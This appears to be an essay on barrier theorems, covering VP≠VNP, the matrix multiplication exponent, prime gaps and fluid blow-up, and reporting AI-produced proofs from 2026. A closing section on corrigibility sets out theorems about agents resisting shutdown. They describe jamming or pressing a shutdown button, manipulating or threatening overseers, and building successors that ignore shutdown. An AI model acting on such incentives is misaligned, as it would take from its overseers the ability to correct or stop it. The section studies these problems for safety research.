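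Valiant showed that the permanent is complete for VNP over every field except those of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. So over all other fields, VP = VNP exactly when the permanent has polynomial-size circuits. In characteristic 2, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and a different polynomial is needed.

Complexity theorists treated VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, partly because a proof that NP is not contained in P/poly would also prove VP ≠ VNP. This follows from Peter Bürgisser's proof that if VP = VNP over a field of positive characteristic, then NP is contained in P/poly. For characteristic 0, his proof also assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI proved shortly before VP ≠ VNP. Nobody knows whether VP ≠ VNP implies that NP is not contained in P/poly.

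### What seemed to stand in the way

Progress before 2026 was very slow. For general algebraic circuits, the best lower bound for the n×n permanent was on the order of n^2 log n, from methods that Volker Strassen and Walter Baur had developed by 1983. Researchers also studied how large a determinant must be to express the permanent, which is a more geometric question. Changing one sign is enough for the 2×2 permanent, since ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). Bruno Grenet showed that a determinant of size 2^n − 1 always suffices, which gives a 7×7 determinant for the 3×3 permanent.

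In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved that the determinant must have size at least n^2/2, so for n = 10 the smallest possible size is between 50 and 1,023. They compared the matrices of second derivatives of the permanent and the determinant. At a suitable point where the permanent is 0, its matrix of second derivatives has rank n^2. For an m×m determinant whose entries are linear expressions in the variables, the corresponding matrix has rank at most 2m wherever the determinant is 0. If the two polynomials are the same, then 2m is at least n^2, so m is at least n^2/2.

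This is a typical rank argument, which attaches a matrix to every polynomial and shows that the matrix has small rank for easy polynomials and large rank for the target. In 2018, Klim Efremenko and colleagues proved unconditional limits on some rank methods, but only for lower bounds on tensor rank and a related measure, not for circuits in general. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, released by Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues in October 2026, gives a broader but conditional result. It shows that VNC^2, a weak theory of arithmetic whose reasoning is roughly that of linear algebra, can prove the best rank-based bounds for constant-depth circuits. It also considers a conjecture that this theory cannot prove any superpolynomial lower bound for general algebraic circuits. If the conjecture is true, no rank argument that stays within the theory can prove VP ≠ VNP.

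Algebraic natural proofs were the other candidate for a barrier. Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk, and independently Joshua Grochow and colleagues, adapted Razborov and Rudich's definition to algebra. The list of a polynomial's coefficients replaces the truth table. A polynomial of degree at most 10 in 10 variables has 184,756 coefficients. The test is a polynomial D in these coefficients. D must have a circuit that is small relative to the number of coefficients, equal 0 on every polynomial with small circuits, and be nonzero on the hard polynomial. The largeness condition holds automatically, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point.

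Many known lower bounds fit this definition, but researchers lacked a reason to think that no such D exists for general circuits. Razborov and Rudich could point to ciphers that had withstood attack for years. Garlík and colleagues observe that in the algebraic case, the assumption that would rule out D is easily seen to be equivalent to the claim that no D exists. The definition therefore never explained why VP ≠ VNP was unsolved.

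The most ambitious plan for a proof was Geometric Complexity Theory, which Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed in 2001. It studies the set of polynomials produced by applying every linear change of variables to the m×m determinant, together with all limits of those polynomials. If an m×m determinant can express the n×n permanent, then this set contains the permanent multiplied by a power of an extra variable to match the degrees. Representation theory breaks up the polynomial functions on this set, and on the corresponding set for the permanent, into standard building blocks. Every block that occurs for the permanent must then occur for the determinant too, so finding a block that occurs only for the permanent would prove that m is too small.

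In 2016 Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no such block exists when m is at least n^25. This is a barrier theorem in the full sense, because it applies to an exactly defined class of techniques and relies on no unproved assumption. It rules out proving superpolynomial bounds by finding blocks that are present in one case and absent in the other. It leaves open the more delicate method of comparing how many times each block occurs.

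### The proofs of November 23, 2026

Anthropic released its proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another less than four hours later. An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote the paper. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that the paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. OpenAI's paper is 30 pages long and comes with about 440,000 lines. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, remarks that the Lean code certifies the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal normally requires.

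Anthropic's theorem is that the n×n permanent needs algebraic circuits of size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). OpenAI's bound is 2^(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). If we ignore the constant factor that the Ω hides in the exponent and take logarithms to base 2, the bounds are n^((log n)^(1/3)) and n^((log n)^(1/4)), or about n^10 and n^5.6 at n = 2^1000. These exponents grow without limit, so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they are still far below the size of the best known circuits, which is around 2^n. A determinant that expresses the permanent must also have size at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), which answers the question that Geometric Complexity Theory was designed for.

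Neither proof uses that theory. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof contains essentially no algebraic geometry. It uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that grew out of the study of matrix multiplication. The theory compares algebraic objects by what happens when many copies of them are multiplied together. This splits the problem into two cases, one settled by a rank argument and the other by a diagonalization. From a first reading, Aaronson thought the two companies' techniques looked similar, since both involve some highly nontrivial "compression" or "shortening" and end with a diagonalization.

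This structure illustrates a gap in how barriers work. As Garlík and colleagues had pointed out a month earlier, the natural proofs barrier does not rule out giving a natural proof of a statement A and then deriving a lower bound from A by an argument that isn't natural. Rank arguments were the standard example of algebraic methods that seemed to have reached their limit, but the new proofs use one. If the conjecture about VNC^2 is true, some step of these proofs must go beyond that theory, and the diagonalization is the obvious candidate.

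Aaronson also credits diagonalization with letting the proofs evade the natural proofs barrier. For Boolean functions, it does so because the property the proof uses lacks largeness, but this explanation can't carry over unchanged to the algebraic proof. OpenAI's bound also covers border circuits, which only have to approximate the permanent arbitrarily well (the Lean proof covers exact circuits, and the paper proves the border version). By algebraic geometry, such a bound implies that some polynomial D is zero on every polynomial with small circuits but nonzero on the permanent, and the property of D being nonzero is automatically large. So if an algebraic barrier exists, the proof must evade it because D is too hard to compute, and if D is easy to compute, the barrier doesn't exist.

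Relativization is even less settled. Aaronson suspects that the arguments avoid an algebraic version of it, but he can't yet explain how. A reader asked in the first comment whether such a version exists. That is the right question to start with, because without an exact definition of a relativizing proof about algebraic circuits, there is no barrier theorem for the new proofs to avoid.

### Where P versus NP stands in December 2026

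P versus NP is still open, and the new theorem does not settle it. As Fortnow explains, every VP circuit has an equivalent circuit of depth O((log n)^2), so the Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is that polynomial-size Boolean circuits of that depth cannot count the solutions to NP problems. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this Boolean statement, which is itself weaker than the claim that NP is not contained in P/poly.

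The gap exists because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit for the permanent has to compute the right polynomial on all numerical inputs, while a Boolean circuit only has to be right on strings of 0s and 1s. A Boolean circuit can also work on the individual bits of a number, which addition and multiplication cannot do in general. To illustrate the difference, Fortnow notes that deciding whether any input makes an AND of ORs true is NP-complete, but a randomized program can quickly decide whether a VP circuit computes a nonzero polynomial by testing it at random points.

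Other experts told New Scientist much the same, as 张 reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Tom Gur of Cambridge thought that the proofs went far beyond earlier techniques but that the reach of the new tools needed more study. Varun Kanade of Oxford said the classical problem still requires new methods.

On December 3, Fortnow went further on the blog Computational Complexity, predicting that no proof of P ≠ NP, by a human or a machine, would appear in his lifetime. He compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. His main reason is that we don't really understand what computation can do. We can't explain why neural networks are so powerful, yet a proof would have to show that no efficient network, with any choice of weights, can find large cliques.

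A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or days, so being sure that AI will fail is like being sure that people would have failed for centuries. Patrick's example was the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Someone might once have called it unprovable because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians proved it using many techniques that did not exist when Kepler stated it.

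The proofs of VP ≠ VNP confirm that the objection succeeds against the argument from the number of things to exclude. It is weaker against Fortnow's point in November that the new technique does not handle the full power of Boolean computation. That specific gap is a reason to think that more work of the same kind won't be enough. But a forecast for a whole lifetime also depends on how long a new idea will take to arrive, and Fortnow's point is little help in estimating that.

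Aaronson doesn't predict when a proof of P ≠ NP will come, and says that for all anyone knows it could be the next day or in a year. His confidence that P ≠ NP is true had fallen from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%. These figures don't measure how close a proof is. But in an interview days before the announcements, he had said that a superpolynomial lower bound for the permanent would be a sign that AI might be close to proving P ≠ NP.

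Smaller results about Boolean circuits would be a more direct sign. In June, a reader commenting on Computational Complexity (2026) said it would be really impressive if an AI proved that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, or even just none in TC0. The reader described both problems as unsolved after almost 40 years of effort. TC0 circuits are essentially neural networks with a constant number of layers, so a lower bound against them would begin to provide the understanding that Fortnow says is missing.

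## When a barrier explains a lack of progress: matrix multiplication, twin primes and fluid flow

The claim that a barrier theorem kept a problem open depends on what people tried and what else they could have tried, and it is hard to check while the problem is open. In 2026 several long stalls ended, mostly through the work of AI systems, and how each one ended is evidence about its cause.

### Conditions and rival explanations

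A barrier explains a stall only if three conditions hold:

1. The failed attempts lay inside the technique class.
2. Methods outside the class were unknown or too costly. Otherwise people would have switched to them.
3. The goal was attainable at all, since no method can prove a false statement.

Even experts can struggle to check the first condition. Garlík and colleagues point out that it is unclear what relativization implies about low-depth circuits, and that the "natural property" inside a given proof can be hard to find.

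A lack of progress can have three explanations other than a barrier. Too few people may have worked on the problem, the conjecture may be false, or researchers may have lacked a tool that the barrier doesn't affect, such as an undiscovered lemma inside the technique class. If the eventual solution lies inside the class, the barrier was not the obstacle. If a record stopped far short of the barrier's limit, the barrier can't be the reason it stopped there.

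### Matrix multiplication and the laser method

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that two n×n matrices can be multiplied in about n^(ω+ε) arithmetic operations for any ε > 0. The school method gives ω ≤ 3. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method recursively to blocks of larger matrices takes about n^2.81 operations. The product has n^2 entries, so ω is at least 2.

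Many researchers expected ω to be exactly 2. Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2, although there was no strong argument either way.

From 1987 on, Strassen's laser method was the main tool for lowering the exponent ω. It starts from a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes a computation with two lists of inputs and one list of outputs. The tensor should take few operations to compute for its size. A high power of it contains many matrix products that share variables. The method sets variables to zero until the remaining products share none, and an inequality by Arnold Schönhage then turns the total number of operations into a bound on ω.

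Strassen got 2.479 this way. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd got below 2.376 with a better family of tensors. Every improvement in the next three decades came from a finer analysis of the same family, according to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026). By August 2026 the record was 2.371177, an improvement of less than 0.005 since 1990.

Barrier theorems seemed to explain the lack of progress. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, showed that the version of the method then in use could not reach an exponent of 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could not get below 2.3078. In 2022, Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou got just below the first limit with an asymmetric variant.

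Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2018), in *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication*, then defined two more general methods. The Solar method allows any way of setting variables to zero, so it also covers the main rival approach, which is based on group theory. The Galactic method also allows rescaling variables by powers of a parameter and letting the parameter go to zero. They proved that neither method can bring the bound on the exponent below some constant greater than 2 using a large class of tensors that includes the Coppersmith–Winograd family.

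### What was missing at 2.37

In late September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω < 2.258, and in early October it released a proof that ω ≤ 9/4. Li traces both proofs to a single new step, which is easiest to see on the tensor that Strassen used in 1987. That tensor describes computing q outputs, where the i-th output is x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀.

Computing x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ directly for every i from 1 to q takes 2q multiplications. But (x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) equals x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) plus a term in λ². Subtracting x₀y₀, dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero gives the i-th output. The product x₀y₀ is the same for every i, so q + 1 multiplications are enough, which for q = 3 means four instead of six.

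The computation resembles multiplying a row of two numbers by a 2×q matrix, but the index i belongs to y in the first term and to x in the second. As a result, in powers of the tensor, the pieces don't combine into one larger matrix product. If the computation were a true matrix product, ω would be at most 3·log(q + 1)/log(2q), which is about 2.32 for q = 3. The laser method instead discards pieces until the rest no longer overlap, which gives a weaker bound of 2.479.

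Li's "untwisting lemma" shows that the pieces do line up, in the limit of high powers. The proof multiplies the tensor by a helper tensor that describes polynomial multiplication. The helper allows a laser-type step to separate the pieces, and it cancels at the end. Strassen's old tensor then gives ω < 2.322, a better bound than the laser method achieved in the following 39 years.

Li explains that the older barriers don't apply to this argument because they cover only proofs that delete or rescale variables in a fixed basis. This argument uses an explicit formula that mixes the variables to compute the helper efficiently. OpenAI's bound of 2.258 came from a member of the Coppersmith–Winograd family, even though variants of the laser method cannot get below 2.3078 with that family.

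One broader barrier still applies. It compares the number of independent multiplications needed to compute a tensor with the number that can be recovered from it, both measured per copy in high tensor powers. If these numbers are r and r^(1−δ), no analysis of the tensor can give an upper bound on the exponent below 2/(1−δ). For the Coppersmith–Winograd family, this rules out any bound below 2.16805.

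Multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each takes 2a − 1 multiplications and returns at least a. These figures put the limit at no more than about 2.20 for a = 1,000 and 2.10 for a = 1,000,000, and it approaches 2 as a grows. The proof of 9/4 uses these polynomial tensors, so this barrier allowed exponents well below 9/4.

The new argument mostly used existing ideas. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), its key step combines a Fourier transform from the work of Henry Cohn and Umans, Strassen's notion of degeneration, and a standard counting technique. OpenAI's proof didn't construct an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon gave an explicit, elementary one with the same exponent.

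So the barrier explains part of the stall. It shows why no refinement of the laser method on the usual tensors would have reached 2.25. It doesn't explain why the record stood at 2.371 when the known limit for variants was 2.3078, or why nobody combined Strassen's tools in this way during the 1990s. The missing-tool explanation fits those two facts better, although people already had the parts of that tool.

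### The last quarter, from 9/4 to 2

On October 22, within three weeks of the new record, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved a barrier for the new method too, in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. They listed the five ingredients of their version of the proof and the rules for combining them, and showed that no combination gives a bound below 9/4.

Their proof assigns a number to every tensor built from the ingredients, and no permitted step can turn a tensor into one with a higher number. A set of r independent multiplications gets the number r, and the product of two n×n matrices gets n^(9/4). Any combination of the ingredients that multiplies n×n matrices therefore needs at least n^(9/4) multiplications. A new ingredient can help only if it violates this assignment. Amanov and colleagues noted that ω would be exactly 9/4 if the assignment agreed with one that respects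 every valid step, but they didn't know whether it did.

On November 24 OpenAI proved that ω = 9/4 over every field. Anyone who spent that month looking for a sixth ingredient could blame a correct barrier theorem for their failure, but they failed because the goal was impossible.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) suggests that the result would also explain why methods stalled near 2.37, since the true value is not 2. That seems wrong, because the result would explain why nobody reached 2, but not why progress stopped short of 2.25.

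### Lower bounds for the same problem

The barrier explanation works best for lower bounds, the attempts to prove that ω is greater than 2. Before November 2026, researchers had shown only that at least a constant multiple of n^2 multiplications is necessary, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n^2, and a constant factor doesn't affect the exponent.

Efremenko, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity*, explained why rank arguments could not prove better lower bounds. For a three-dimensional tensor with side N, these arguments cannot prove that the computation needs more than 8N multiplications. The tensor for multiplying n×n matrices has side n^2, so the limit is 8n^2, and no rank argument could show that ω exceeds 2.

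All three conditions hold here, or very nearly hold. *More barriers for rank methods, via a "numeric to symbolic" transfer* (2019) calls rank methods "by far the main technique" for such lower bounds. Other methods, such as the substitution method, had also given only constant multiples of n^2. The goal was attainable, since ω > 2 is true, and the proof that worked came from outside the class.

As Maier describes it, the argument starts from the assumption that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers prove that such networks can be compressed only so far, so the algorithm can't exist. Williams's circuit bounds also derive a lower bound from an algorithm, but here the algorithm is hypothetical.

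The theorem is that multiplying n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. This exceeds 8n^2, the limit on rank methods, only when n is above 65,536. Rank methods were therefore not barred from proving a bound this strong for matrices of ordinary size, but they could not have proved that the exponent is above 2. The new bound applies to arithmetic circuits, and Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that there is still no such bound for Boolean circuits.

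### Twin primes and the parity problem

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. The main tool for problems like this is a sieve, which estimates how many primes a set contains from simple counts, such as how many members are divisible by 2, by 3 or by 6. Atle Selberg found that such counts cannot distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number, a limitation called the parity problem.

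The whole numbers from 1 to 30 already show the effect. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2·2·3 has three.

| | Even number of prime factors | Odd number of prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers | 13 | 17 |
| Multiples of 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Multiples of 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiples of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Multiples of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Primes | 0 | 10 |

As the range grows, the two columns approach equality in every row except the last. If an argument using only the counts could prove that the odd group contains primes, it would also prove this for the even group, which contains none. So this is a barrier theorem of the same form as the ones about P versus NP.

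For example, Chen Jingrun proved that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is either a prime or a product of two primes. A sieve alone can't determine which of the two p + 2 is.

Another approach is to require both numbers to be prime but allow a larger gap. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. James Maynard soon reduced this to 600 with a new type of sieve, which Terence Tao also developed, and in 2014 the collaborative Polymath project lowered it to 246. The bound drops to 6 if one assumes the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, under which primes and similar sequences are spread very evenly among arithmetic progressions.

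The Polymath project also showed that 6 is the limit for pure sieve methods. At least two of the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6 must agree in whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors, so parity doesn't prevent a sieve from showing that two of the three are often prime. But the counts are compatible with the two that agree always being n and n + 6, in which case every pair of primes the sieve finds would differ by 6.

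Some methods get around the parity problem. In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec proved that there are infinitely many primes of the form a^2 + b^4. They used information about how the numbers in the set factor, as well as the usual counts. Nobody has done the same for twin primes. The barrier is therefore a good explanation of why sieves have not settled the conjecture, assuming it is true.

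The barrier at 6 cannot explain why the record for prime gaps stayed at 246 for twelve years, because 246 is far above 6. Four improvements then appeared in five days. Julia Stadlmann published 240 on August 31, the company Axiom Math published 212 on September 3, Anthropic followed with 188, and Weijie Su, an OpenAI researcher and statistics professor, announced 186 on September 4. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) is an interview with Su.

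Su had only basic training in analytic number theory and gave simple prompts to an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. The model stayed within the Maynard–Tao sieve. The sieve's weights involve pairs of divisors, and the proof works only if the least common multiple of each pair breaks into factors of suitable sizes. The model found conditions under which the small prime factors of one divisor make up for larger ones in the other, which let the sieve use more weights.

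This improvement used methods within the technique class, so the obstacle at 246 was a missing lemma or too little effort. Going from 186 to 6 would take a different kind of advance. Su warned against assuming that the same methods will get below 100, and said that reaching single digits without extra assumptions would need an essential improvement of the sieve. The parity problem is an obstacle only to bounds below 6.

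### Blow-up in fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes. The regularity problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. Viscosity smooths the flow. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear term, which describes how the flow carries itself along and can move energy into smaller and smaller eddies.

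Without outside forcing, a fluid's total energy never increases, and a natural plan was to use this to prove that blow-up can't happen. But the restriction gets weaker at small scales. If we shrink a flow pattern to a thousandth of its size, multiply its velocities by a thousand and make it evolve a million times faster, it still solves the equations. Energy is proportional to speed squared times volume, so it changes by a factor of 10^6 · 10^(−9) = 1/1,000. Violent motion in a tiny region can therefore have very little energy.

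Tao showed in 2014 that a large class of such plans must fail. He replaced the nonlinear term with an average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of itself. The averaged equation obeys the same energy law, and its nonlinear term satisfies the same standard size estimates. Yet Tao constructed a smooth starting flow from which the equation's solution blows up.

In this flow, nearly all the energy collects at one scale before moving abruptly to a smaller one. Each stage is so much shorter than the one before that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The energy has to collect before each move, because viscosity would have time to absorb it if it spread over many scales at once.

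A regularity proof that used only the energy law and those estimates would also apply to the averaged equation, where the conclusion is false. The technique class is well defined, and the theorem is unconditional. The theorem does not rule out proofs that use finer structure destroyed by the averaging, such as the equation for vorticity (the local spin of the fluid).

The third condition failed in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported on September 8 that an internal OpenAI model had produced a proof of blow-up for the real equations. That proof allowed a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so it did not rule out regularity without a force. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no force, as Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes.

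Tao's theorem had correctly identified methods that would fail to prove regularity, but methods outside that class would have failed too. Unlike the oracle that misled researchers about interactive proofs, the averaged equation also correctly indicated how the real equations behave. Tao had proposed a program for adapting the construction to the real equations. Someone who read the 2014 theorem only as advice to find cleverer regularity proofs would have drawn the wrong lesson.

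### The selection effect

People usually look for barriers where they are stuck, so a list of famous open problems with barriers is weak evidence that barriers prevent progress. Efremenko and colleagues call barrier results "excuses" and observe that Boolean complexity has more of them, and fewer lower bounds, than arithmetic complexity. Barriers could be holding back Boolean complexity, but researchers also have more reason to look for barriers in a field where little else is working.

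Cases that break the pattern are more informative. VP ≠ VNP stayed open for 47 years without a convincing barrier against general lower-bound proofs, and the prime-gap bound of 246 lasted twelve years with the nearest barrier at 6. Long stalls can therefore happen without a barrier. Amanov and colleagues proved their barrier before progress had stalled. Barriers found that early are a fairer sample, and a list of them could be used to count how often progress later stops where the barrier predicts.

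### Would ten years of failure by AI be evidence?

In October 2026 Gasarch asked whether a problem that AI has failed to solve for ten years could safely be assumed to be beyond known techniques. He answered "probably not", because AI will not have made every connection between the parts of mathematics within ten years, and because companies might stop running their systems on mathematical problems.

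We can easily address the second reason by counting years of serious effort instead of calendar years. The first is stronger, and matrix multiplication supports it. Experts worked on the exponent for decades with nearly all the parts of the 2.25 proof available, so their failure did not show that known techniques were insufficient. A failure by AI would be better evidence, since AI can try far more combinations of techniques, but it still would not have tried all of them.

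The false conjectures add a reason that Gasarch doesn't give. Ten years of failed attempts to prove that ω = 2, or that fluid flow stays smooth, would have revealed nothing about the strength of known techniques, because no technique can prove a false statement. A test of those techniques would also need equally serious attempts to prove the opposite.

It would also need a record of the failures. Before the Navier–Stokes proof, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). His remark doesn't identify the problems, the methods or the amount of computation, and without those details nobody outside the company can tell which techniques were properly tested.

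## Corrigibility: theorems about agents that should accept shutdown

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down. Several theorems show that a standard kind of agent tends to lack it. Like the relativization barrier, each theorem covers a precisely defined class and shows which assumptions a successful design could drop. It is less clear that these theorems explain why the problem has been hard.

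### The shutdown problem

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This offers little protection against a very capable AI, which could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. The AI would have a reason to do this even without a survival instinct, because with almost any goal, it will achieve more if it keeps running.

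Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a mathematical problem. An agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximizes expected utility, which means that it gives every outcome a number and chooses the action with the highest average. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one function that meets five conditions:

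1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The third condition matters because an agent that gains from shutdown might do something harmful just to make the programmers press the button.

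One could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still gain from avoiding shutdown, so it would search for ways to influence the programmers without doing anything the penalty's definition covers. They wanted a design in which the incentive never arises.

### Utility indifference

Suppose a factory robot gets 100 points for finishing its work and 20 points for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. If there is a 10% chance of a press, its expected score is 0.9·100 + 0.1·20 = 92 points. Jamming the button reduces the score for finishing to 95 points but lowers the chance of a press to 1%. The expected score is then 0.99·95 + 0.01·20 = 94.25 points, so the robot jams the button.

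Raising the payoff for shutdown to 150 creates the opposite problem: the robot now does best by pressing the button itself. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if the payoff for shutdown is too low, and to cause one if it is too high. A payoff of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the robot's prospects changed.

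Utility indifference, Armstrong's proposal, keeps the balance by adding a correcting term to the payoff for shutdown. For each action a that the agent can take before the button is pressed or not, the term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. If the robot leaves the button alone, f is 100 − 20 = 80. A press is then worth 20 + 80 = 100 points, the same as no press. If it jams the button, it gets 95 points in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. After a press it still shuts down, because f depends only on the earlier action and can't change which final action scores best.

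The correction causes the remaining faults by making the agent act, until the button is pressed, exactly like a U_N-maximizer that is certain nobody will press it. Suppose the robot has to write software for heavy machines. Software that obeys the button gives the payoffs above. Software that ignores it saves a little effort, so normal operation is worth 101, but a press is worth −1,000 because the machines keep running. The correcting term rises to 101 + 1,000 = 1,101, so after correction a press is worth −1,000 + 1,101 = 101. The robot therefore chooses the software that ignores the button, however bad the result of a press would be.

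This violates the fourth condition, and no other correcting term would help, because any agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer before a button press will take the extra point. If obedient machines lower U_N at all, the fourth and fifth conditions contradict each other when read strictly. Soares and colleagues concluded that someone has to decide how much utility an agent should give up to preserve shutdown. Setting no limit is a bad answer, because the agent might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down.

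The other fault is an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points if it lands heads and nothing if tails. An agent that only watches expects 5 points. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the correcting term makes a press worth 10 as well. Building the arm raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10, so the agent builds it, which violates the third condition.

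Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating expectations might fix the second fault. They suspected, but did not prove, that no simple combination of U_N and U_S meets all five conditions.

### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved results about a much wider class of agents. These agents need not maximize expected utility, but their preferences over lotteries must meet certain conditions. A lottery here is a probability distribution over trajectories, which are possible histories of the agent and its surroundings.

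In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions might make the chance of a press 10%, 1% and 50%, but they affect nothing else. The theorem has six premises:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses this to evaluate its current options.
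- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between outcomes that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
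- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. In the proof, the agent doesn't care about the attempt itself, so the three actions differ only in how likely they make a press, and Better Chances determines its choice.

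The natural premise to drop is the third, by training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but Thornley argues that this is unreliable. A powerful agent could block the button, build a decoy, threaten people or hide whatever would make them want to press it. Training might give the agent a separate aversion to each trick it covered and none to the others. These aversions might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

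The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. The Second Theorem shows that having no preference is rare if preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If the agent is exactly indifferent, any improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it.

In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and for each length it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each short-run outcome with each long-run outcome gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of the option set, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence when it is shut down. The problem comes from combining completeness with sensitivity to small gains, and an agent without that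 sensitivity would be of little use.

Manipulating the button takes time and energy, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem shows that patient agents will sometimes use time and energy this way. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it is shut down right after the first step or after a second step with no discoveries. By transitivity, it would rather discover no facts and then 101 than discover 50 and then be shut down, so it will give up 50 facts to stay on for another step. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. The theorem again assumes complete preferences.

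These theorems are about preferences, and the claim that useful agents will "often" interfere with the button is an informal conclusion from them. It depends on how much an agent must give up to interfere and how often it gets the chance. Thornley examined the theorems' conditions and found none that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that keeps it shutdownable.

### Shutdown requests as evidence

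In the First Theorem, nobody asks the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds a step in which a person can make that request. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people may come to prefer shutdown. The agent may also dislike trajectories in which it defies a request, which would violate the theorem's premise about button manipulation. Thorstad concludes that the theorem supports fears of a catastrophe only with further assumptions about what agents believe and how little they respect human preferences.

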